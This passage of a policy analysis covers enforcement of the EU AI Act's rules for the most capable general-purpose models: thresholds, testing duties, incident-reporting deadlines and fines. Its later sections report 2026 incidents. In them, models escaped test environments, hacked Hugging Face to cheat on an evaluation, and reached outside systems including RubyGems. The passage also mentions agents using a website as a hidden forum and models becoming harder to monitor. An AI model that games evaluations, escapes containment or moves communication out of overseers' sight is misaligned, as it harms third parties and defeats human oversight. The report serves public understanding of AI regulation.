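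The Commission's questions and answers say that it "may" update the threshold, but Article 51 says that it "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has some discretion over when an update is necessary. However, negotiators chose the figure in 2023, and the case for keeping it weakens as more models exceed it. Bertuzzi sees a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable for companies. Reviews at fixed dates would ease this tension, since companies would at least know when the figure might change.

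Raising the threshold to 10^26, for example, would automatically cover fewer models, but more of the capable ones would be covered only if the Commission designated them. The Commission could avoid this by raising the threshold and adding a capability test for models between 10^25 and 10^26. It would first have to choose the benchmarks and decide what score indicates that a model is dangerous enough to include.

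## Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and enforcement

Under Article 55, the provider of an upper-tier model must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Article is short, and most of the practical detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted that chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of the expert working groups.

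### Testing the model and judging its risks

Article 55 requires evaluations to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Under the Code, testers must also try to bring out everything the model can do, using the skills and tools a realistic attacker would have. If a model fails a hacking test only because nobody gave it the right software, the result is poor evidence that the model is safe. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they looked early and found nobody qualified.

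For the second duty, a signatory first writes a framework setting out how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies possible systemic risks, works out how each could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. If the risk exceeds the level it set, it must add safeguards, such as filtering the training data or blocking dangerous requests, or hold the model back. It explains its reasoning in a report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

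Each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. This is the weak point, because a company competing to release a model first has a reason to set the level high. Letting companies choose makes some sense while there is no scientific consensus on where the limits should be, and the AI Office can object to a lax framework.

The Code is meant to counter this by making particular people inside the company answerable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by Viola's department, explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance that this management works. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

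### The dispute over fundamental rights and democracy

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The third draft, from March 2025, also listed risks that signatories could choose to consider, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

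Eight people who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Virkkunen that month. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks was "never the intention", and that a code of practice could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed. Their examples were models that took extreme political positions, helped to manipulate elections or contributed to discrimination. In their view, the draft had confused which models belong in the upper tier with which risks providers must assess. They argued that a model's capabilities may decide whether it enters that tier, but its provider then has to assess every kind of systemic risk.

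The Act's preamble supports them, since it lists discrimination and harm to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports them less, because it covers risks specific to the most capable models, and discrimination is not specific to those models.

The final Code partly addressed the objection. It dropped the optional list, and signatories must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole when they look for systemic risks, then assess any they find. But they have to assess only the original four risks in every case, so a provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights and not assess the matter further.

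The AI Office may not accept that conclusion. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the other four (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Commission's early priorities have been narrower. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against devoting enforcement "solely to cyber-offence and loss-of-control systemic risks" (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Her concern has some basis, because apart from copyright, the Commission's first requests to companies were mostly about security and safety testing.

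### Reporting incidents and protecting the model

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
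| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what the provider knows about the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its own response. The root cause analysis can come later. The provider then updates the AI Office every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. The law firm act legal is not certain that this principle will hold in practice.

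Providers report near misses only when they form a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident. A provider might therefore never report a model that escaped from a test but did no damage, although the AI Office would probably want to know about it.

The fourth duty is to protect the model against theft and misuse. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the Code requires signatories to decide which attackers they must be able to resist, which must include non-state outside hackers and the company's own insiders. The chapter also covers attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company's systems, which Viola raised as a possibility in Lugano in 2023.

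### Viola's warning and the powers that followed

Viola discussed the AI Office in spring 2024, shortly before the Commission formally set it up. Hersey (2024) reports in *EU's AI office taking shape but it faces challenges* that Viola expected it to grow to 150 people over time and become "quite an office". Viola also warned that developers might be unwilling in future to share their models with regulators for inspection. Hersey paraphrases this warning, so it is unclear how strongly Viola put it.

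His forecast of the office's size was close. In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, who probably overlap with the 36-person evaluation unit. By Virkkunen's numbers, a little under a third of the office works on the safety of advanced models.

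The warning also proved reasonable. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At that time, the Commission could request access but had no power to require it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers and, if that is not enough, require access to a model so that the AI Office or independent experts can evaluate it. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

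If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can issue a second one and fine the company if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The law therefore addresses Viola's worry about unwilling developers, but the Commission does not appear to have used its power to compel access to a model so far.

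### The laboratory incidents of 2026

The first big test of these rules began just before the powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

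OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

Two other cases illustrate the uncertainty. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv confirmed with the Commission that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm whether they had tried to exploit security flaws, as claimed. The company also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" quite narrowly.

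The Act allows such a reading. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the Act does not list as a separate category. A company that follows the Code could therefore have to report a break-in that does little lasting damage, while one that doesn't could argue that it need not. OpenAI signed the Code, but it still has to judge whether a breach is serious. In the RubyGems case, outsiders made the matter public.

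In late August the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers general questions about how they secured their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. By October it had turned to the incidents. Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

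In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Its questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The inquiries had not yet led to a fine or a restriction on any model. In September, OpenAI disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, but it was under heavy public pressure at the time, so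 the Commission may deserve only part of the credit.

### Whether the Act covers testing

A formal case would face a legal obstacle because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who had signed the March 2025 letter, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such incidents.

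The Commission's stronger argument against applying the exemption is that Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", and both sets of models ended up in real systems. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

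The exemption would be much harder to invoke for a model already on sale in the EU. MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased, but Stan reports that one of them was the company's flagship, Sol. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

Timing may cause another dispute, because the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Fining a company for safety practices that continued after that date would be easier to defend than fining it for the break-ins alone.

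### Is enforcement too slow and too thinly staffed?

The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission took until October to send formal questions about incidents disclosed in July, and was still studying the answers in December. When enforcement began, Axel Voss, another signatory of the March 2025 letter, spoke of the AI Office's "lack of capacities". In a November open letter, The Future Society and two other organisations asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations.

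Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, went further and told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models at all and could at most impose fines. But Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen. Regnier is closer to the text of the Act, but Scannell has a point, because the Commission uses this power by asking the provider to withdraw the model and can fine it for refusing. It cannot remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

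The Commission defends its staffing by pointing to the technical backgrounds of its safety team, and it plans to draw on the scientific panel and specialised AI safety firms. Virkkunen also told Euractiv that some providers had not received the August requests because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Close contact is a fair reason not to send everyone the same questions, but it is less reassuring after the AI Office found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate.

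The complaint about speed is the weaker of the two, because four months is not long to prepare a case that a company could challenge in court, particularly when the law is unclear. Haste would also carry political risks. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Thin staffing is harder to excuse. Outside experts can test a model, but the AI Office still needs enough of its own staff to notice when a company's account is incomplete, especially as new generations of models appear every few months.
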